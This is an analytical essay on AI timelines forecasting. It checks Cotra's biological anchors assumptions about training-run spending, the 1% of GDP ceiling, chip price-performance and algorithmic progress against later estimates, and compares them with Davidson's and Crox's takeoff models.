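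A year of a company's R&D also differs in scope from a single project. GPT-4.5 alone cost an estimated $390 million, so OpenAI's 2024 R&D computation was about 13 times its largest run. But some of that R&D went into other models, and some of the work on GPT-4.5 may have taken place before 2024. Cottier and colleagues tried to count the computation behind individual models and estimated it at only 2.2 times the final run. The gap between 2.2 and 10 probably exists mostly because a company's R&D includes basic research and abandoned ideas that belong to no particular model.

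The ratio is also lower in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, such as between jobs or while researchers look for a bug. If chips did half as much computation per hour in experiments as in final runs, OpenAI's ratio of 10.4 in dollars would be 5.7 in FLOP. Dollars are the right unit for testing the ceiling, because Cotra calculated it from a budget.

By the most comparable count, the frontier ratio is at or above the top of Cotra's range, and a ratio of 5 was too low. A ratio of 10 would halve her ceiling but would not change her forecast before 2040.

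### Reinforcement learning and the meaning of "final run"

When Cotra wrote, a final run usually had a clear beginning and end. The developer started with random parameters, trained the model once and stopped. Language models now go through at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

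A developer can run the second stage many times on the same pretrained model. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and an early o3 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with extra training worth between 1% and 30% of the computation in the base model. Such a model took 1.01 to 1.3 times the computation of its base if the count starts from random parameters, or 0.01 to 0.3 times if it includes only the new training. The two counts differ by a factor of at least four, and either is a reasonable basis for the cost of the final run. Denain and Wu count pretraining and later training but include each base model only once, which is sensible for a company's total. An estimate of the cost of reaching a given level of ability has to include the base model every time.

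The boundary with experiments is also unclear. If a developer tries 20 versions of a reinforcement learning setup on the same base model, keeps the best one and trains it further, the early part of the winning run began as an experiment. An older model may also write the problems and sample solutions that a new model trains on. The older model's computation doesn't adjust the new model's parameters, but the new model couldn't have learned the same things without it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicts that the leading company will end up using 20% of its computation to generate synthetic data and 35% for research experiments, with smaller shares for actual training runs and for outside customers.

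A FLOP also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining gets 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that reinforcement learning gets 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much. A forecast that converts dollars to FLOP at the pretraining price will overstate how much computation a developer gets, and the error will grow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the run.

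### How large 1% of GDP is

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP a year for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and at 0.8% for NASA during Apollo, equivalent to about $244 billion. These figures imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion, so the 1% a year that Cotra allowed a megaproject is now about $305 billion.

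The historical support for the 1% ceiling is weaker than it appears. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra estimated that the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of one year's GDP in total, spread over five years. Five years of spending at 1% would cost nearly three times as large a share. She put Apollo at 3.6% over its four peak years, or 0.9% a year, which is more than Berg and Ho give for all of NASA in its peak year, so one of the two estimates must be wrong. Cotra said she used national GDP because it offered more reference points, but she saw room for a detailed estimate of what a firm would pay, based on the share of the benefits it could keep.

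The table lists sums that could be compared with her ceiling of 1% of GDP. The shares all use a GDP of $30.5 trillion, although GDP in 2026 is somewhat higher.

| Quantity | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of Grok 4's final run, 2025 | $0.49 billion | 0.002% |
| OpenAI's computation, all uses, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's computation, all uses, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% |
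| Amazon's planned capital expenditure, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, in today's money | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Cotra's yearly allowance for a megaproject | $305 billion | 1% |
| Planned capital expenditure of four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.4% |

### One developer's bill

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That is a sixth of 1% of GDP. If spending tripled in each of the next two years, it would pass 1% of GDP in 2028, whereas spending on Cotra's path reaches that level in 2042. Her 1% covers the whole project, including salaries, so a developer's total bill is a fairer comparison than the cost of a run. The comparison is still imperfect because the bill includes the cost of serving customers, which brings in revenue but doesn't train models.

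In 2024, 74% of OpenAI's computing bill was for R&D. If the share was the same in 2026, R&D computation cost about $37 billion, or roughly $29 billion in 2020 dollars. Cotra's path has a $1.4 billion run in 2026, which implies a $7 billion project if the whole project costs five times as much as the final run. OpenAI was therefore spending about four times as much on R&D computation in one year as her model implies for an entire project. In 2024 it spent only 1.6 times as much, so most of the excess is recent.

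If a tenth of that R&D computation still went to final runs, OpenAI spent more than $3 billion on them in 2026. There are no public estimates of runs that size. Perhaps outsiders haven't identified them, or perhaps final runs now take well under a tenth of R&D computation. The second explanation is plausible because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calls GPT-5 an exception to OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more computation with each generation. Epoch AI expects larger runs to return because developers have far more computation relative to the size of their runs than they used to.

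### Capital expenditure is a different quantity

People most often compare Cotra's ceiling with the capital expenditure of the big technology companies. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, July 2026), and Alphabet has raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE). Together, the four companies are spending well over twice the yearly allowance, 16 years before spending on Cotra's path reaches its ceiling.

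But her ceiling is for a single actor, and none of the four spends 1% of GDP. Amazon comes closest, and its capital expenditure also pays for warehouses. Much of the computing equipment also goes to other uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and guesses that their AI labs use roughly half of that share, while cloud customers and recommendation systems use the rest. The five developers with the most capacity probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. A company's chips may train a competitor's model, since SpaceX rents out computers to both Anthropic and Google.

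Capital expenditure also buys equipment that lasts for years, whereas a training run uses up only a part of its value. Alphabet's plans show how much difference this makes:

- Alphabet spends about $200 billion in 2026. Suppose that all of it buys AI computers and that half of those go to Google's AI lab, which makes $100 billion.
- At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the equipment loses about $32 billion of its value over the first year.
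- If the lab divides its computation as OpenAI did in 2024, a tenth of this, or about $3 billion, goes to final runs.

The result is about 0.01% of GDP, excluding older computers that the lab still uses. That is about twice Cotra's $1.4 billion for 2026 (about $1.8 billion after inflation), whereas the headline figure is hundreds of times Cotra's.

A developer needs far more equipment than a run uses up, which is a problem for the ceiling. If a run costs $305 billion and about 9% of that goes on energy, it uses up some $280 billion worth of equipment. Equipment loses roughly 24% of its value in nine months, which is about the longest that a run makes sense. The developer would therefore need computers worth about $1.2 trillion on the day the run began. Cotra's budget for the whole project is $1.5 trillion over five years, so the computers alone would take more than three quarters of it. The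 project could afford them only by renting them or by earning money from them afterwards.

Berg and Ho's imagined national project also spends far more in total than on its final run. It spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and then trains one model for 100 days. They calculate that the run would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 240 times the estimate for Grok 4. The run would use up $40 billion to $50 billion of the hardware's value, or around 0.15% of GDP. A project on the scale of Apollo could therefore stay far below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP for the final run.

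Amazon and Alphabet are each investing about $200 billion in capital expenditure in a single year, which is relevant to some early readers' doubt that a company could ever pay for a project on this scale. Neither company needed government help or proof that transformative AI (TAI) was near. They can invest this much partly because customers pay for the equipment, and a company could not count on that revenue if it used all its computers for one run. Still, a limit of around 1% of GDP for a single company looks more reachable than it did in 2020.

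### Experiments and algorithmic progress

Most of the surprising spending is therefore on things that Cotra's path was never meant to cover, such as serving customers, equipment for future years and research that isn't tied to a particular model. If a forecaster replaced her $1.4 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion or Amazon's $220 billion, the model would treat every dollar as if it bought FLOP for the final run. John Crox's 2025 revision, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, avoids part of this problem. It has a separate input, the length of the training run, for how long developers use their chips for a frontier model instead of for smaller models and experiments.

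Experiments affect the forecast date through the algorithmic progress they produce. If a forecaster adds the cost of experiments to the cost of the final run and also uses the historical rate of algorithmic progress, they count the experiments twice, because that rate already reflects the experiments' results.

Leaving them out altogether causes a different error. Cotra's algorithmic progress continues at a fixed pace, whatever developers spend on research. In the research equation of *GATE*, by contrast, a steadily growing budget leads to:

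long-run rate of progress = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of the research budget

As before, λ measures how strongly progress responds to money, and φ measures how quickly progress gets harder. If the growth rate of the research budget halves, the rate of progress eventually halves too. A forecaster who extends the algorithmic progress of the early 2020s is therefore also assuming that R&D budgets will keep growing as they did then. For OpenAI, this has recently meant tripling its total computing bill in a year. The equation treats research as one sum of money, so a developer short of researchers or good ideas would gain less from more chips than the equation implies.

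Spending on synthetic data and reinforcement learning belongs with the final run. It doesn't fit neatly into algorithmic progress, because both shape the finished model directly and a developer would have to pay for them again to train another model from scratch in the same way.

A developer convinced that TAI was within reach could also move computation from experiments to one large run without raising new money. If OpenAI had put half of its 2026 computation into a single run, the run would have cost $25 billion, or about $20 billion in 2020 dollars. Cotra's spending path doesn't reach that sum until around 2034. OpenAI would have had to stop most of its research and keep far more chips working together than any known run has used.

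## How far a spending error moves the forecast date

Cotra's assumed spending was too high in 2025 and grew too slowly afterward. How far these errors move her forecast date depends mainly on how much computation transformative AI (TAI) needs. A calculation using a single compute requirement, instead of her whole distribution of requirements, is enough to show why.

### A formula for the date

Take the effective compute of the largest run in the starting year and count the orders of magnitude (OOMs) between it and the requirement. Developers close this gap by spending more, buying better chips and using better algorithms. The three gains multiply, so their OOMs add up:

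years to affordability = gap in OOMs ÷ (spending growth + price-performance growth + algorithmic growth, all in OOMs a year)

Davidson's summary of his model for Open Philanthropy uses the same sum, and describes the result as distance divided by speed.

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.301 ÷ T orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. On Cotra's path, spending doubles every two years, which adds 0.151 OOMs a year to effective compute, and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which adds 0.120. If the required computation also halves every two and a half years, that adds another 0.120, and effective compute grows by 0.391 OOMs a year, or about 2.5-fold.

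An error in the starting level is then easy to convert into years. If the 2025 run costs 2.6 times less than Cotra assumed, developers start 0.41 OOMs lower and need about one extra year. Her conservative starting value of $300 million delays the date by 1.3 years.

The formula stops working when spending reaches its ceiling. After that, spending grows only with GDP, at 3% a year or 0.013 OOMs, and the date comes from a different equation:

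years to affordability = (gap − OOMs between the starting run and the starting year's ceiling) ÷ (price-performance growth + algorithmic growth + GDP growth)

The growth rate of spending has dropped out of the formula. The starting level has effectively dropped out too, because a run that costs half as much adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to both terms in the first bracket, and the two additions cancel.

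### A requirement eight OOMs away

Suppose the $1 billion training run that Cotra assumes for 2025 falls eight orders of magnitude short of the compute needed for TAI. At her chip price, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so TAI would require 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2025 algorithms, or about 1.6 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The 2020 figure is several times the median for her medium-horizon anchor.

The forecast date is 2047. Developers close 6.8 of the eight OOMs at 0.391 OOMs a year by 2042, when spending reaches 1% of GDP, and the other 1.2 at 0.254 OOMs a year. If they closed all eight at the faster rate, it would take 20.4 years and the date would be 2045.

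Suppose instead that spending starts at $0.5 billion, roughly what Grok 4 cost, and grows 2.4-fold a year, as it has for the largest runs. Without a ceiling, the forecast date would be 2038. With one, spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2032, when a single run costs about $300 billion, and then grows only as fast as the economy for 15 years. The forecast date is again 2047, because by then a run costs about $470 billion on either path, even though one path reached the ceiling a decade earlier.

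Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date much more than correcting spending does. Cotra had spent little time on this input. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites a December 2022 estimate by Epoch AI that the required computation halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. If the gain is threefold (0.477 OOMs) a year, Cotra's own spending path reaches the requirement in about 2036. If spending is corrected too, the date is about 2034.

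| Inputs | Gap of 8 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's spending, requirement halves every 2.5 years | 2047 | 2035 |
| Spending from $0.5 billion, growing 2.4-fold a year | 2047 | 2032 |
| Algorithmic progress of threefold a year | 2036 | 2030 |
| Both corrections | 2034 | 2029 |

If the gap is four orders of magnitude, faster spending alone brings the forecast date forward by about three years. The requirement is then 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and developers meet it on both paths before they reach the ceiling.

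### When faster spending matters

Faster spending growth moves the forecast date earlier by at most three and a half years. This happens when the gap is about 4.2 OOMs, because the faster path then meets the requirement just as it reaches the ceiling. With a smaller gap, the faster path has less time to pull ahead. With a larger one, Cotra's path has time to catch up, and beyond 6.8 OOMs the gain is zero. Her short-horizon anchor, at its median requirement of 10³² FLOP, is met nearly three years sooner, the genome anchor less than a year and a half sooner, and the medium-horizon anchor no sooner.

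Other growth rates make little difference. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year, the highest of Epoch AI's estimates, the greatest possible gain is a little over four years. Even a developer who had spent 1% of GDP on one run in 2025 would have been at most about six years ahead of Cotra's path, under her assumptions about chips and algorithms.

With faster algorithmic progress, the eight-OOM requirement is met sooner, while Cotra's spending is still below its ceiling, so the spending path again affects the forecast date, by about a year and a half. But faster progress also leaves less time for differences in spending to accumulate. With threefold algorithmic progress, the corrected spending path is never more than two years ahead, whatever the gap.

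Spending reaches the ceiling ten years earlier on the observed trend than on Cotra's path, but the level of the ceiling still has little effect on the forecast date. For the eight-OOM requirement, raising the ceiling from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP moves the date from 2048 to 2046.

### What the sketch leaves out

Cotra spread her estimate of the computation required over 22 orders of magnitude, and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* calls this distribution the most subjective factor in her forecast. Part of the distribution covers the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough, in which case more spending would not bring the date forward.

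Between 2030 and 2050, effective compute on her path rises by about 6.8 OOMs and the probability that someone can afford TAI rises from 8% to a little under half. This gives a rough conversion of nearly six percentage points per OOM. In 2030 the largest run costs about $40 billion on the corrected path and $5.7 billion on hers, a difference of 0.85 OOMs, so the correction adds something like five points to the 8%. This uses the average slope over 20 years, and the true slope near 2030 could well be lower because she cut the small requirements. By 2050 the correction adds nothing, so it leaves the median of 2052 unchanged, but it raises the risk over the next five years by perhaps half.

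In the full model, spending slows as it approaches the ceiling, whereas in the sketch it grows without slowing until it gets there. If spending follows a standard S-shaped curve, Cotra's path is still nearly a fifth below the ceiling in 2047. The corrected path is practically at the ceiling by then, so it arrives first after all, by about four months.

**Limits on algorithmic progress.** This omission is more serious. The spreadsheet behind the tournament comparison caps the total gain from better algorithms after 2025 at two OOMs for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for evolution. Progress of threefold a year reaches a three-OOM cap in a little over six years. Under that cap, the eight-OOM requirement can be met in about 2045 instead of 2036, and the two spending paths again give the same date.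 The 2036 date in the table assumes that at least five OOMs of algorithmic improvement remain to be found. Someone who enters a faster rate of algorithmic progress without raising the cap will see only a small part of the effect.

Cotra assumed too much spending and too few FLOP per dollar for 2025, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the size of the largest run. The spending shortfall disappears once both spending paths reach the ceiling, but chips will still deliver three times as many FLOP per dollar as she assumed if they improve at her rate from 2025 on. For the eight-OOM requirement, this moves the forecast date from 2047 to 2045.

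### The 2020 model with the tournament's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute's analysts tested the real spreadsheet by keeping Cotra's distribution of requirements and her ceiling, and replacing her other main inputs with those they inferred from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They ran the superforecasters' median answers, an aggressive set and a conservative set. The aggressive set combines the panel's 5th-percentile chip price with its 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress, and the conservative set does the reverse.

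| Inputs | TAI affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

With the median answers, the probability of transformative AI by 2070 is about 35%. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, most of the difference from Cotra comes from how fast spending doubles, the largest single driver, and how fast the price of computation halves.

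The sketch reproduces that ranking. The next table changes one input at a time for the eight-OOM requirement, with the gain from algorithms capped at three OOMs. Before any change, the forecast date is 2047.

| Input changed | Cotra | Superforecasters | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of spending | 2 years | 8.4 years | 2057 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2055 |
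| Largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | 2049 |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2046 |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2.5 years | 1.6 years | 2045 |
| All five | – | – | 2082 |

The starting level of spending, 29 times lower than Cotra's, delays the forecast date by only two years. Spending that doubles every two years grows 29-fold in less than ten years, and the ceiling then removes most of the remaining difference.

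Changing the five inputs one at a time moves the forecast date by a net total of 17 years, but changing them all together moves it by 35. The combined shift is larger because developers have to wait for cheaper chips when spending hardly grows, and that wait is much longer if chips also improve slowly.

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, but this barely moves the forecast date. The analysts checked whether they should have slowed the panel's rate, as Cotra had slowed the rate in the image-recognition data she used. They estimated that she had slowed it by a factor of 1.7. Applying the same factor to the panel's answer gave a halving time of 2.7 years, but the model's output did not change significantly. This is probably because the gain is capped at three OOMs, which take 16 years at the faster pace and 27 at the slower one, so progress reaches the cap long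 before 2082 either way.

The same model makes spending look decisive in the rerun and irrelevant in the earlier example because it has a spending ceiling. The ceiling limits how much earlier the forecast date can move if spending grows faster than Cotra assumed, but nothing limits how much later it can move if spending grows more slowly. On the tournament's path, the largest run of 2100 costs about $17 billion, less than 1% of what the ceiling would allow.

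The rerun is better read as a test of the model than as a forecast for 2090, because the two inputs that most affected its result are both out of date. Spending on the record run passed the panel's 2050 figure in 2025, and price-performance has recently doubled in under two years, not the assumed four. The aggressive answers of the tournament's experts gave a 51% chance by 2050, and were the only tournament inputs to give a result above Cotra's best guess. The experts' other answers gave about the same results as the superforecasters'.

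The superforecasters' views on spending, chips and algorithms don't explain their scepticism either. They gave TAI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, and gave 13% to artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound change. Their views on those inputs only lower the probability of TAI to 35%. The rest of their scepticism must come from something else, such as a belief that TAI needs far more computation than Cotra thought, that computation isn't enough, or that the economy would not grow by 15% in a year even with AI that can replace human labour. The analysts also warn that the result depends on Cotra's estimates of how much computation TAI requires. If the true requirement is low, TAI could arrive very soon even if the inputs grow as slowly as the panel expects.

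### Sensitivity in Davidson's model

Davidson's model contains the same effect under another name. In it, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year after investors wake up, and by about 0.4 once the run can't take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Spending growth of 97% a year contributes 0.42 OOMs of the faster rate, well over half. After the share stops rising, spending grows 22% a year and contributes only 0.1 OOMs, about a quarter.

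The four-OOM step from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes eight years at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year. This simplified calculation leaves out AI speeding up the work. In the full model, extra bottlenecks lengthen the step to about 12 years, and the AI speedup then shortens it to about five.

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* compares five scenarios with and without AI automation. In the main scenario, the step takes 5 years with automation and 14 without. In the high-requirement scenario, it takes about 16 years with automation and 64 without. Across the scenarios, automation makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. Automation also raises spending, and Davidson calculated that AI's contribution to spending growth overtakes that of human investors once AI does about 45% of cognitive tasks. For research on chips and algorithms, the threshold is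 about 25%. An error in the assumed growth of investors' spending therefore matters most early in the step, before AI drives much of the growth.

In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI analyzes how strongly each input affects the results. It calls this parameter importance analysis "superficial" and gives more weight to its Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges.

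A second Monte Carlo analysis changes only the computation needed to automate everything, so it tests that input more cleanly. The median date for full automation is 2043 when the median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP and about 2034 when it is 10³¹ FLOP. Lowering the requirement by five OOMs therefore moves the date about nine years earlier. For comparison, Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of GDP was 2.4 OOMs above her $1 billion figure in 2025.

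In the sampled runs, low requirements also go with fast growth in spending. If AI is easy to build, the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips when AI begins to matter, so developers can raise that fraction quickly. The remaining gap may also be small. Davidson attributes most of the sampled runs in which the step takes less than a year to this combination, together with the chance that AI is already doing much of the research by then.

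Open Philanthropy gives three reasons why Davidson's median is ten years earlier than that of Cotra's model with the same requirements: a higher spending maximum, faster progress through automation, and the possibility of using enormous amounts of computation to run AI systems once they are trained. It doesn't say how many years each reason accounts for, but the sketch gives an upper limit for the effect of the spending maximum. Davidson's maximum of 1% to 3% of world output is about 3.5 to 11 times Cotra's in 2025, or 0.5 to 1 OOM higher. If chips and algorithms improve at Cotra's rates, this difference accounts for at most two to four of the ten years.

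## What moved the forecasts between 2022 and 2026

Between August 2022 and November 2026, forecasters who had built on compute-based models brought their dates forward several times. Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. John Crox's update of Davidson's model moved its date for full automation from 2040 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project came to expect that AI would outperform human AI researchers in 2027. Few of the reasons they gave for these changes concerned how much a developer would pay for a training run.

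### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Two years after finishing the 2020 report, Cotra put the probability of TAI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her model had given 18% by 2036. The new figures were her own rough expectations, not the output of a new model.

Most of her reasons were about what TAI would require. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that could do most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the development of better AI, which could do the rest.

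She had also assumed that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills quickly, as people do, and that developers could only train this ability with long tasks and late feedback. She now thought the model might not need this ability. Without it, the horizon H in the formula for the neural-network anchors would be shorter, and the required computation would fall in proportion. She gave separate weight to the possibility that making a language model like GPT-3 much larger would be enough. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years, on some tests much faster than forecasters expected.

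The market downturn of 2022 made a $1 billion run by 2025 look a little less likely to her. But she now expected spending and research to respond to progress in AI, with impressive systems attracting more of both. Davidson built the same idea into his model a year later as the investors' wake-up.

The doubt about 2025 spending can't have mattered much. Replacing the $1 billion with her conservative $300 million would have delayed the date by only about a year, while her median moved ten years earlier. The effect of spending responding to progress is harder to estimate because she didn't put a number on it. The lower bar for TAI probably explains a good part of the ten-year shift, and that part reflects a change in the event she was forecasting rather than a change of mind about when it would happen.

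### Crox's update of Davidson's model

Davidson's model gave 2040 for full automation with its preset inputs, and a median of 2043 over many simulations. Full automation means AI that could do every task people were paid for in 2020, after at most a year of work to fit it into a business. In 2025 Crox updated the model's growth rates to match Epoch AI's data and re-estimated how close existing AI was to automating research.

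In the original settings, effective compute in the largest run grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. The settings that Crox lists can be used to work out how much of this gap came from spending. In the original, the share of world output that goes to AI chips grows 19% a year, world output grows 3%, and the largest run's share of the chips grows 55%, so spending on the largest run grows 1.9-fold a year. Research inputs grow 18% a year plus population growth, and each doubling of inputs gives 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so efficiency grows about 1.24-fold a year. The remaining growth, about 1.06-fold a year, comes from better chips.

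| Growth per year | Original settings | Epoch AI's data | Gap in OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars for the largest run | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.06 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.24 | 3.0 | 0.38 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 12 | 0.68 |

Money accounts for less than a fifth of the gap and algorithms for more than half. The 1.6 for chips is the top of Crox's range of 35% to 60% a year, and it is the value needed for a product of 12. At 35%, the product is about 10 and money accounts for a fifth of the gap. To reproduce the threefold algorithmic progress, Crox kept Davidson's assumption about returns to research and assumed that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

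Crox also lowered the computation required for full automation, which Davidson had set at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He started from what AI could already do, guessing that systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI R&D. He estimated their size at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six OOMs. Going from 2.5% takes a little over five, which puts the requirement at 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four OOMs below Davidson's.

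| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates from Epoch AI | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Together, the two changes move the date by less than the sum of their separate effects, because a lower requirement leaves fewer years for faster growth to make a difference. The new growth rates bring the date forward by more than five years if Crox applies them first, and by three to four if he applies them second. If faster spending accounts for about a fifth of that, it brought the date forward by a year at most. This split is rough because, in the original settings, the largest run reaches its maximum share of the world's chips around 2029, and spending then grows much more slowly.

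The larger of the two changes has weaker evidence behind it. Crox pointed to tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In mid-2024 METR found that two leading models did about as well as a fairly good researcher given 30 minutes. On a later set of research engineering tasks, the best systems matched human experts given about four hours. Neither result gives a percentage of R&D tasks, and Crox says the 2.5% is hard to ground empirically. He warns that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially.

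After reaching an estimate of late 2028, Crox reintroduced spending as a constraint. If the trends continued to about 2030, each leading developer would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next models and about as much again to serve its customers. Crox thought that unlikely unless AI already looked very close to full automation. In his central scenario he therefore slowed the growth of computation from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold a year by 2030, and slowed algorithmic progress half as much.

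By the end of 2028 the brake leaves the largest run about 2.5 times smaller than it would have been, which is four or five months of progress at 12-fold a year. Crox's central scenario still reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, before the brake has had much effect. His aggressive scenario reaches it by the end of 2026 and his conservative one in 2035. The mean he reports, 2030, is roughly the average of the three dates, so it depends heavily on the conservative scenario. In that scenario the largest developers train their 2035 models in data centres that cost about $15 billion, which looks very low compared with the $220 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

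Crox later conceded that the data centres in his other scenarios were probably too cheap as well. He noted that GPT-4.5's training run had cost only about 5% of what OpenAI spent on computation in 2024. If that share is typical, rather than something like half, the runs in his scenarios are still possible, but the developer would have to spend far more in total than the costs he had checked. He accepted that, in that case, the update no longer established that its scenarios were financially feasible.

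### How the error in the 2020 report divides

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used Crox's figures to explain what had gone wrong in Cotra's report. He concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, but had ignored the length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was 200%. Using figures from Epoch AI, he gave yearly growth of 3.6-fold in real computation and 3.0-fold in algorithms, for a total of 10.7-fold, compared with a total of 3.6-fold for Cotra and Davidson.

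That last number is probably a mistake. After 2025, effective compute on Cotra's path grows about 2.5-fold a year, the same as in Davidson's original settings, so the gap was wider than Alexander wrote.

His comparison of spending has a more serious problem. Astral Codex Ten treats real computation as the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and run length. His reported 3.6 equals the product of three of Epoch AI's growth rates: 1.9 for the purchase price of the cluster, 1.35 for chips and 1.4 for run length. If those are his inputs, "willingness to spend" in his table is the price of the computers. Cotra counts spending on chip-hours, so in her model a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Her 1.41 therefore already includes run length and should be compared with 1.9 × 1.4, or about 2.7. Direct estimates of the cost of a run give 2.4 or 2.5.

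| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's data | Gap in OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars for the largest run | 1.41 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.35 | 0.01 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.32 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 10.8 | 0.64 |

Spending makes up over 40% of the gap in growth rates in this comparison, so "pretty close" is too generous. But the table compares a forecast for the years after 2025 with measurements from the years before. Cotra expected spending to grow 2.6- to 3.5-fold a year until 2025, at least as fast as it actually grew. Whether she was wrong about the slowdown depends on what developers spend in the second half of the decade, and the public record of single runs has barely changed since Grok 4.

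2025 is a fairer year for checking Cotra's assumptions, because her figures and the estimates both cover it. The largest training run that year used about as much computation as she had assumed, so the difference is in algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become four times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, whereas a threefold gain each year would make them 243 times as efficient.

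| Input | Cotra's figure for 2025 | Estimate for 2025 | Effect on effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, in 2020 dollars | $1 billion | $390 million | −0.41 OOMs |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | +0.51 OOMs |
| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | 4 | 243 | +1.78 OOMs |
| Effective compute, 2020 algorithms | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | +1.88 OOMs |

By 2025 developers had about 75 times as much effective compute as Cotra had forecast, a difference of 1.88 orders of magnitude (OOMs). In her forecast, growth of that size takes nearly five years. Nearly all of the difference came from algorithms, and developers spent less than she had assumed. Algorithmic efficiency has increased about 243-fold since 2020, or about 100-fold using Epoch AI's lower estimate from 2022. Even the lower figure is 1.4 OOMs more than she assumed, well above the error in either of the other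 inputs.

So Alexander was right about the main cause, although his table doesn't quite show it. Cotra assumed slower progress than her sources implied, but that was not the main reason for the error. No source she had would have led her to threefold progress a year. The image-recognition study she relied on implies 1.7-fold progress a year, so using it unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap. The fastest rate she cited was 1.9-fold a year, from software for linear programming, a type of optimisation problem, which halved its running time every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. According to Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, Grace's 2013 study of six fields pointed to halving times between 13 and 36 months.

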